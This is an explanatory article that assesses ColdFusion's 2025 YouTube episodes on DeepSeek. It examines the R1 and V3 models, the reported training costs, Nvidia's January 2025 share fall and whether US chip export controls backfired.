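# ColdFusion on DeepSeek and the US–China AI race

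## What did ColdFusion publish about DeepSeek?

ColdFusion is a YouTube channel of narrated documentaries about technology, business and science, which Dagogo Altraide makes in Perth, Australia. In January and February 2025 he released two episodes on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had just published a language model that anyone could download and that was roughly as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1. American technology shares fell sharply a week later. The release also intensified the debate over whether the United States could stay ahead in AI by keeping advanced chips out of China.

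Altraide studied mechanical engineering at the University of Western Australia, according to a publisher's author note, *Dagogo Altraide*. The channel dates from December 2007. In its description, reproduced in vidIQ's *ColdFusion YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), Altraide claims to create and narrate every video, though the credits of both DeepSeek episodes also name a second producer, Tawsif Akkas. The channel had 1.3 million subscribers when the trade outlet Tubefilter (2017) interviewed Altraide. By October 2026 it had 5.3 million subscribers and 588 videos, with recent ones averaging about 19 minutes, according to OutlierKit's *ColdFusion YouTube channel analysis*. Its 2025 episodes covered subjects as varied as Vietnam's economy, California's water, an artificial heart and Porsche's profits, according to TheTVDB's *Season 2025*, a user-edited list. Altraide told Tubefilter that research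 took about three days for a video on current news and up to two weeks for one on a company's rise and fall.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chat model, in December 2024. It released R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that many of its layers contain a large set of separate sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a routing step scores these experts and runs only the few with the highest scores, plus some shared experts that always run. As a result, each token uses about 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the total. The arithmetic needed to produce a token depends mostly on those 37 billion, but the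 model needs enough memory for all 671 billion because the next token may use different experts. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time, though it trailed both on short factual questions in English.

The technical report also measures compute, the processing power that goes into training or running a model, in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days if every chip worked throughout. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 version of the US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. The GPU-hours cover only the training run, the computation that produced the model. They exclude earlier research and the cost of serving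 users afterwards, which matters a great deal for the claim that V3 cost under $6 million.

R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1, in 2024, but published few details of how it was trained. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It started from the base version of V3, before any chat training, and first made an experimental model, R1-Zero. It gave R1-Zero problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, but no human-written solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

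The training signal comes from comparing the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets a score, its "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0 (ignoring the format reward), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces a rare success on a hard problem more strongly than a routine success on an easy one. The method also saves memory and computation because it doesn't need the second large model that the usual alternative uses to estimate how good an answer is.

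During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. Guo and colleagues therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable worked examples and added a reward for staying in one language. They then trained it on writing and other general tasks, and finished with a round aimed at helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

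DeepSeek's comparison with o1 on three well-known tests looked like this, in per cent correct:

| Test | Content | R1 | o1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 |

DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" when it announced the model. That seems fair for mathematics. R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME 2024 is meaningless because the contest has only 30 problems, which makes the gap about a fifth of one problem. OpenAI's o1 scored higher on science questions and much higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, with 47.0 to R1's 30.1.

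Even the mathematics results call for some caution, for two reasons. First, Guo and colleagues had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so they took its scores from OpenAI's own reports, and nobody ran the two models under identical conditions. Second, V3's training data extend to July 2024, months after the AIME problems became public. The team filtered out text that matched test questions but concedes that this kind of filter misses paraphrases. Neither problem would turn a near-tie into a large gap. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, written from Stanford soon after the release, also paired R1 with o1 and V3 with GPT-4o.

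DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download the model, modify it and sell products based on it. The company called R1 "fully open-source". "Open weights" is more exact, because DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data.

DeepSeek released six much smaller models alongside R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek took existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, and trained them further on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models as well.

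### The two episodes

Neither episode seems to have a public transcript. For the January episode, the evidence is its titles, its length and the channel's description, which show its subject but not its argument. For the February episode there is also TwinMind's *How A Chinese Villager Shook Silicon Valley [DeepSeek Founder]*, a summary generated by note-taking software. Because the summary isn't in Altraide's words and gets the founder's name wrong ("Liang Wenfang" for Liang Wenfeng), it can support an outline of the story but not quotations from anyone.

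The January episode, *China's DeepSeek* (Altraide, 2025), came out on the 29th, nine days after R1 and two days after the fall in share prices, and runs for 18 minutes and 42 seconds. In the description, Altraide offered "a deep look" at the news around the release and its consequences, and mentioned OpenAI's accusations of theft, "a stock market flash crash" and "a small AI model from China".

The episode has gone by two titles, "China's DeepSeek - A Balanced Overview" and "China's DeepSeek Sparks Global AI Race", which is the one TheTVDB lists. It isn't clear which came first. A viewer would expect a balanced overview to weigh competing claims, but the second title already claims that DeepSeek started the race. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Washington had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, and DeepSeek built R1 in response to a type of model that OpenAI had released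 months earlier. DeepSeek may well have intensified the race, or convinced many more people that a race was under way.

"A small AI model" is hard to defend as a description of R1. R1 had 671 billion parameters, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the biggest open models then available, had 405 billion. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights fill about 671 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Dell's catalogue page for R1, which reproduces DeepSeek's model card, lists only servers with eight data-centre chips as compatible.

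More charitably, Altraide may have meant the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, or the distilled models, which range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smaller distilled models do run on ordinary computers, and some are impressive for their size. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But the distilled models are Qwen and Llama models with extra training, and they were not what DeepSeek compared with o1. A viewer who took the phrase literally would think that DeepSeek had matched o1 with a tiny model, when it had built a very large one and run a small part of it at a time.

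"Flash crash" is also the wrong term. In finance it usually means a plunge that mostly reverses within minutes or hours, often one in which automated trades set off more automated trades. The standard example is 6 May 2010, when US share indexes dropped steeply and regained most of the loss in about half an hour. GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* recorded that the Nasdaq was still down at the close on 27 January 2025. Perhaps Altraide only meant that the fall was sudden, but the term suggests a market malfunction, while a loss that lasts to the close looks more like investors changing their minds about what AI companies were worth.

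The February episode followed on the 11th and lasts 14 minutes and 33 seconds. Altraide (2025), in *How A Chinese Villager Shook Silicon Valley [DeepSeek Founder]*, turned from the model to Liang, setting out to tell viewers who he was and what his philosophy was. The episode may originally have had a different title. A video feed listed ColdFusion's *The Origins of DeepSeek* with only 1,452 views, which for a channel of this size suggests it had just been released. The entry has no date, but no other ColdFusion episode of 2025 fits that title so well. If it is the same video, the title changed within hours, since TheTVDB's record of the episode dates from the day of release and already has the "villager" title. The earlier title would suit a company history, while the later one sets a lone outsider against an entire industry and leaves out much of what the episode apparently covered.

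According to TwinMind's summary, the episode starts with Liang, a teachers' son from a village in Guangdong who is good at mathematics and goes to one of China's leading universities. During the financial crisis, he and some classmates try using machine learning to predict markets. He later founds High-Flyer, a hedge fund that comes to manage billions, and runs it as one of China's larger quantitative funds for years before Silicon Valley hears of him. In 2023 he turns to building AI of human-level ability and spins off DeepSeek as a research company with no outside investors. The episode then seems to contrast DeepSeek with Silicon Valley, describing its quiet founder, inexperienced recruits, minimal hierarchy and free models. R1 shakes the American stock market, the chip restrictions appear to have backfired, and Liang goes home for the New Year to a hero's welcome. Towards the end, the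 episode covers his new standing with the Chinese government, questions about military uses of AI, and Australia's ban on DeepSeek for government employees.

ColdFusion does not appear to have made another episode about DeepSeek. TheTVDB lists 31 more titled episodes for 2025, and the company's name is in none of the titles. Several are about AI, mostly its failures, such as "Apple's AI Disaster" and "Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong". The only title about China winning a technology race is about thorium reactors.

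The record for 2026 is less complete. OutlierKit's selection of the channel's recent hits includes "OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble" and "The AI Industry is a Complete Mess" but nothing on DeepSeek or Chinese AI. The recent videos that CreatorDB's *ColdFusion* (2026) discusses are about SpaceX, digital collectibles and Apple's new chief executive. Neither source lists every video, and Altraide could have returned to DeepSeek briefly in a video whose title doesn't mention it. Judging by titles alone, ColdFusion's coverage of DeepSeek ended 22 days after R1's release, before much of the evidence now relevant to it existed.

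## Was DeepSeek as cheap as claimed, and why did Nvidia's shares fall?

According to TwinMind's summary, the February episode presented DeepSeek as proof that a company could innovate with far fewer resources than Silicon Valley used. It attributed a $1 trillion fall in American shares to R1, and reported that Nvidia was recovering slowly but still down and that investors were more reluctant to back American AI companies. In the description of the January episode, Altraide doesn't mention what DeepSeek spent.

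Most coverage at the time relied on a single figure, a cost of under $6 million to build DeepSeek's model. The figure comes from DeepSeek and is probably accurate, but it covers much less than many readers assumed.

### The $5.6 million calculation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the training run into stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final training for chat took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

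2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 rental price is an assumption. DeepSeek didn't rent the servers, and this wasn't its only training run, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out. A rental price is still a fair way to value two months' use of a chip, since it includes a share of what the owner paid for it. But a company that buys its chips has to pay the full price upfront. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American rival Anthropic, put the cost of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, at around $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's training cluster would cost about $41 million, seven times the headline figure.

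DeepSeek disclosed the main omission in the same passage of the technical report, where it excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. This work can be expensive. A whole team spent several months developing one of V3's most important features, a compressed form of the memory that a model keeps of the conversation so far, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Salaries are missing too. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, and four such salaries would cost nearly as much as the V3 training run.

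The $5.6 million figure is also for V3, while the model that alarmed investors was R1. News reports often treated the two as one. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter, put the "under $6 million" at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of developing OpenAI's o1. But o1 was the counterpart of R1, and DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for the experimental R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this was on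 top of the cost of the base model. Together the two cost just under $5.9 million, so people who said R1 cost "under $6 million" were, by coincidence, about right, although they were citing the figure for the base model. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which the supplement says used older A100 chips.

### Is the figure believable?

Many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* tested this with arithmetic that anyone can repeat. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

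6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. At full speed, 2,048 H800s would finish pre-training in roughly 12 days. DeepSeek reported about 55 days, so its chips achieved only 23% of their theoretical maximum. Epoch AI therefore considered the reported cost "if anything high" for such a model, and found no evidence of underreporting.

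The percentage may be low because V3's experts sit on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel between chips in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated that sending the data to the experts would alone take about 11 days over the cluster's slower connections. Returning the results, and repeating the exchange when the model adjusts its parameters, could make the total longer than the entire run. DeepSeek avoided this delay by transferring data while the chips were calculating, and by arranging the experts so that those on neighbouring chips tended to work on the same tokens.

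*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's number. It assumed a lower price per calculation, so it estimated a cost of only $2.9 million. The hours are therefore a better basis for comparison than the dollars.

This evidence is incomplete because, as Amodei observed, outsiders can't verify how much text DeepSeek trained V3 on. They can verify the model's size, since its weights are public. If DeepSeek used twice as much text as it reported, the cost would double to about $11 million. The reported cost would then be a serious misstatement, but V3 would still be cheap by the standards of the time.

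DeepSeek's figures also look ordinary beside other developers'. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many, and performed about as well or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from V3's mixture-of-experts design, and a secret stock of chips isn't needed to explain it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 258,000 for the reasoning stage of MiniMax-M1, a model of broadly similar design to R1. The MiniMax figure is higher than the one DeepSeek reported for R1, but of the same order of magnitude.

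Patel and colleagues made a more pointed accusation about R1. They noted that the original paper gave no computing figures and argued that DeepSeek had left them out deliberately, because they would have shown that it had more chips than it had publicly suggested. Epoch AI, working from the same paper, put the training cost at about $1 million. The figure DeepSeek eventually published was less than a third of that. Epoch AI had to guess some of the settings, and assumed 64 attempts at each problem where DeepSeek used 16. The disclosure counts against the accusation, although it is DeepSeek's own account and covers only the successful runs.

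### What DeepSeek spent in total

The company as a whole was not cheap. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, which they shared for trading, research, training and serving users. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million. They were more certain of a lower figure, and were "confident" that hardware spending had exceeded $500 million over the company's history. Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, that the estimates rest on anonymous industry sources. The $1.6 billion estimate is about three times the lower figure, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But even $500 million is about 90 times the V3 figure.

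These amounts are easy to confuse because they measure such different things:

| Whose figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for V3 | $5.6 million | Chip time for the final training run |
| DeepSeek, for R1 | $0.3 million | Chip time for the further training that turned V3's base model into R1 |
| Amodei, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few tens of millions of dollars | Training a rival model |
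| Patel and colleagues | Over $500 million | Hardware bought over the company's history |
| Patel and colleagues | $1.6 billion | Servers shared by DeepSeek and High-Flyer |
| Patel and colleagues | $944 million | Operating those servers |

None of these contradicts DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues did call the $6 million figure "wrong", but they were objecting to people treating one part of the cost as the total. They argued that Anthropic, likewise, would not need to raise billions of dollars if training Claude 3.5 Sonnet were its only expense. Allen made a similar point to Congress, but he mistakenly said the figure left out post-training. The table in the V3 report includes it, at $10,000.

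Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but disputed that DeepSeek had done for that sum what cost American companies billions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, had cost only tens of millions to train, 9 to 12 months earlier. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so a model like V3 could cost about eight times less than Sonnet without beating the trend.

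The conclusion depends heavily on that extra factor of two, which is the judgement of a competitor relying partly on private tests. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed roughly as well as Sonnet. If those tests were right, the trend predicts a cost only three or four times lower. Amodei gave no exact cost for Sonnet, but if it was $30 million, V3's was a little over five times lower, which would put DeepSeek somewhat ahead of the trend. Either way, this was a good result in a field where costs were already falling quickly. Amodei thought the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve it.

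The episode's claim about "far fewer resources" is therefore reasonable if it refers to the training run, but misleading if it refers to the company, which had thousands of advanced chips and a hedge fund to pay for them. Liang said in an interview that money had never been the problem, and complained instead about the bans on advanced chips. Some critics suspected that DeepSeek had also saved money, without disclosing it, by training on data taken from OpenAI's models.

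### The fall of 27 January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, from about $142 to $118.50, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The drop cut the company's market value by $589 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* reports that the previous record loss for a single company was $279 billion, also set by Nvidia, in September 2024.

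Shares in other companies that depended on AI spending also fell. Broadcom and Arm, which design chips, and Oracle, which runs data centres, each lost more than 10%. So did TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Dell and Super Micro, which build servers around those chips, fell by at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1%.

The $1 trillion in TwinMind's summary is plausible as a round total. Nvidia's $589 billion loss accounts for well over half of it. Broadcom and TSMC were each worth a little over $1 trillion, so their losses add at least another $200 billion, and Oracle, Arm and many smaller companies make up much of the rest. The exact total depends on which companies one includes, so the Nvidia figure is more reliable.

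Investors seem to have valued Nvidia so highly because they expected technology companies to keep buying enormous numbers of its chips. When DeepSeek apparently matched the best American models with a few million dollars' worth of computing, they seem to have concluded that other companies could copy its published methods and would need far fewer chips than planned. Patel and colleagues described the mood as a belief that the world no longer needed more compute and had already built too much.

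According to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), R1's very low price also led people to worry that AI models would become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers and thin margins. DeepSeek charged about $2.20 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. If OpenAI and its rivals could no longer charge high prices, they might struggle to pay for their data centres. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's small one. R1's low price was therefore weak evidence about how many chips a model needs, but it gave investors in American AI companies reason to worry about profits.

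The V3 report gave the $5.6 million figure in December, a month before Nvidia's shares fell, so the figure alone doesn't explain the timing. R1 changed what the figure seemed to mean. V3 competed with ordinary chat models, but R1 was the first publicly released model to match o1's kind of reasoning, which made OpenAI's lead look much shorter. R1 also showed users its reasoning as it worked, while o1 showed only the final answer. Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons for the attention R1 received. Allen agreed that people enjoyed the feature, and thought that public excitement and the model's Chinese origin drove the media coverage, which then drove the fall in shares.

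Allen's explanation fits the dates. American markets were open for four days between R1's release and the fall, so R1's test results did not cause an immediate panic. It also fits Google's experience. According to Patel and colleagues, Google had released a comparable reasoning model a month earlier, at a lower price, and received little attention. Nobody can prove why investors sold that morning, but the spread of the story probably mattered more than any new technical fact.

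### Does cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

Within a day of the fall, some commentators were arguing that investors were wrong and that more efficient AI could increase demand for chips. They cited the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. When a resource does more work for the same money, people find more uses for it, and total consumption can rise.

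Whether it does rise depends on how strongly demand responds:

chips needed = amount of AI used × chips needed per unit of use

Suppose a new method cuts the chips needed per task to a tenth. If people then use AI for five times as many tasks, the total need for chips halves. If they use it for twenty times as many, the total doubles. In this example, the investors who sold were in effect betting that use would grow less than tenfold. The paradox applies only if use grows more than that, so citing it doesn't show that demand for chips will rise.

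Jeremy Kahn argued in the Fortune newsletter that cheaper models would lead to much more use of AI. The cost of running models had held back their use in big organisations, so cheaper ones would make many more applications worthwhile. But Kahn added that Nvidia might end up with a smaller share of a much bigger market, because its advantage was greatest in training and rival chips competed better at running finished models.

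Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, AI companies spend the same amount or more on making a smarter model instead of saving the money, because a better model is worth so much to them. He called the drop in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Patel and colleagues considered the Jevons argument overhyped but closer to the truth than the panic, and said that new models were already affecting the prices of H100s and H200s. Amodei's view calls for some caution because his business needed investors to keep believing in expensive models, but his prediction was easy to test.

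Nvidia's revenue in the last quarter it had reported before the fall was $35.1 billion. It then grew as follows:

| Quarter ending | Revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026, up 65%. Growth then accelerated, and the third-quarter revenue announced on 17 November 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and 3.3 times the quarterly figure from before the selloff. Data centres supplied about 93% of that revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the company expected about $130 billion in the following quarter.

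Nvidia's shares also recovered. They were still below their earlier price when the February episode came out, but in November 2025 they closed at $186.52, according to Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) stock surges amid Blackwell-driven AI boom*. That was about 31% above their level before the fall. Any reluctance to fund American AI was either brief or too weak to stop the spending on data centres.

The prediction that efficient models would shrink the market for Nvidia's chips was therefore wrong. Nvidia's sales figures show that demand for AI grew faster than efficiency reduced the need for chips. But they don't show that efficiency caused the extra demand, as the Jevons paradox requires. The largest technology companies already had huge building plans, so Nvidia's sales might have grown just as fast if DeepSeek had never existed.

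The recovery doesn't prove that selling in January 2025 was foolish, either. A share price reflects a range of possible futures, so it can fall 17% without anyone being sure of the worst one. Investors had reason to think that cheap models might hurt Nvidia. The weakest part of their reasoning was treating the cost of one training run as the cost of competing in AI, because DeepSeek had itself spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware, much of it Nvidia's.

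## Did US export controls backfire?

According to TwinMind's summary, the February episode argued that the export controls backfired. When the Biden administration limited China's access to AI chips, Liang reworked DeepSeek's training to need fewer of them, and the resulting model "humiliated" Silicon Valley.

The export controls failed to stop a Chinese company from building R1, and it is partly true that they made DeepSeek more efficient. Either could be called backfiring, but the word normally means that a policy left its target better off than no policy would have. The evidence that the controls did this for Chinese AI is much weaker.

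### Which chips DeepSeek could buy

High-Flyer started buying chips well before the controls. Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a profile of the fund in the Chinese magazine 暗涌Waves, describes a first computing cluster with 1,100 chips and a second, costing 1 billion yuan, with about 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many by mid-2022, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from CSIS, the think tank where Allen works.

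TwinMind's summary wrongly puts the A100 purchases in 2023, after the United States had banned sales of the chip to China. It isn't clear whether Altraide or the software made the mistake. The date matters because DeepSeek has operated under export controls for its whole existence, but it started with a large stock of chips bought before the controls.

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. CSIS reports that American officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the 2017 V100 chip, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design an alternative that stayed under one of the limits. They didn't know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds tiny fuses into its chips so that it can disable a defective part and still use the rest. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without reducing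 their processing power, and sold them to China as A800s. The H800 was a lightly re-engineered version of the H100, the A100's much faster successor.

Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, although this includes some chips that few people used for AI. The legal chips were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

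Nvidia then made the H20 for China, which Amodei described as less efficient for training but more efficient for running finished models. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, announced in Beijing that Washington had approved a licence, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. In December, however, Caixin Global (2025) reported that shipments had not resumed. That month President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

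| Chip | Main difference | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's best until 2022 | Until October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | A100 and H100 with slower links | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | Nvidia's best in 2023 | Never |
| H20 | Weak at training | Until April 2025, then by licence from July 2025 |
| H200 | H100 with more memory | By licence, under the policy of December 2025 |

DeepSeek could therefore have bought its H800s legally if it did so before October 2023. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips included 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, which were legal at the time, and 10,000 H100s, which were not. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any H100s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

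Some Chinese news reports claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, but DeepSeek later specified H800s in Nature. V3's design is also evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for that model. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, noticed that many of DeepSeek's techniques were ideal for chips with slow links. It would be odd to spend months on such techniques if the company had trained on H100s.

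### What the H800 changed in V3

A model as large as V3 doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among several. One common method, tensor parallelism, splits every layer. Eight chips might each hold an eighth of a layer and do an eighth of the arithmetic, but at every layer they have to combine their partial results before the model can continue.

This is only practical with fast links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the speed of the links within a server as 400 gigabytes a second for the H800, down from 900 for the H100, so the same exchange takes 2.25 times as long. Suppose a layer takes 80 microseconds of arithmetic and 20 of exchange on H100s. On H800s, which do this arithmetic about as fast, the exchange takes 45 microseconds, so the whole layer takes 125 instead of 100 and the chips spend more than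 a third of that time waiting.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when it trained V3. Instead, it gave whole layers to different groups of chips, which worked like an assembly line, with each group passing its results to the next. This required much less communication, but chips at the far end of the line sat idle until work reached them, so DeepSeek fed text in from both ends at once. Each chip also had to hold more of a layer, so the engineers had to save memory elsewhere. For example, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the chips recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them.

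This "forced efficiency" was impressive engineering, but it mostly recovered performance that Nvidia had removed from the chip. It gives no reason to think V3 would have cost more to train on H100s.

The controls also had little to do with some of V3's efficient features. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduces traffic on the network between servers. That network was slower than the links inside a server, but Nvidia had not slowed it to comply with the controls, so the same limit would have made sense with H100s. The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the arithmetic on any chip.

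A shortage of chips may have been a stronger incentive than slow links. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, about an eighth as many, which gave it an obvious reason to economise. Liang apparently agrees. In a leaked transcript from 2026, translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he says that American companies don't develop the ability to cut costs "because they don't have to do it".

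Still, DeepSeek might have been efficient with computing power even without the controls. Amodei denied that they were the main cause of its innovations and credited its talented engineers. CSIS adds that high-frequency trading firms, which compete to react to the market nanoseconds before anyone else, are obsessed with getting the most out of their computers. High-Flyer had been doing this kind of work for years. Even the episode seems to have presented thrift as an old habit of Liang's, since TwinMind's summary mentions his dissertation on tracking moving objects with a cheap camera. The controls probably determined which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on and made them work harder on efficiency, but didn't create their interest in it.

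### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

Many commentators in both countries thought the controls had backfired. The United States had tried to keep China from building advanced AI, yet a Chinese company had nearly matched o1. If clever engineering could make up for inferior chips, restricting chips seemed pointless, and it might even teach Chinese companies to do without advanced ones. A Chinese AI engineer made a broader version of this argument in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a reply to Amodei published by Geopolitechs. The engineer accepted that controls could affect the pace of AI development, but thought they couldn't stop AI from spreading.

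CSIS agreed that the 2022 rules were badly designed but argued that DeepSeek's success reflected the delay before export controls have an impact. Allen repeated this argument to Congress. Companies use AI chips for years after buying them, so a model released in January 2025 can run on chips bought legally in September 2023. Its release is therefore weak evidence of how well the October 2023 rules work.

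Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought the controls would succeed if China couldn't get that many chips by then, and he didn't think they were designed to keep out a few tens of thousands. He argued that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases, but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is hard, and a million chips may be difficult to smuggle physically. He saw DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because without them the company would probably have bought only H100s.

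This argument is convenient for a competitor, because almost any Chinese success could be explained by saying the controls haven't taken effect yet. Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies also fits poorly with the engineers' statement that regulation had limited their cluster. But he gave a date by which the shortage should matter, and by 2026 there was some evidence on whether it did.

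### Liang's account of the compute gap

In July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors began circulating on the Chinese internet. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript, Zhang reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Bloomberg couldn't verify it either, but its sources said Liang had suspended a fundraising round partly out of frustration over the online reports, according to Fortune (2026). That suggests the leak was at least partly genuine, although the exact wording and numbers could still be wrong.

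In the minutes, Liang tells investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". He attributes the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which arrived in the previous two months. It believes it uses about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Liang says that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for China's best.

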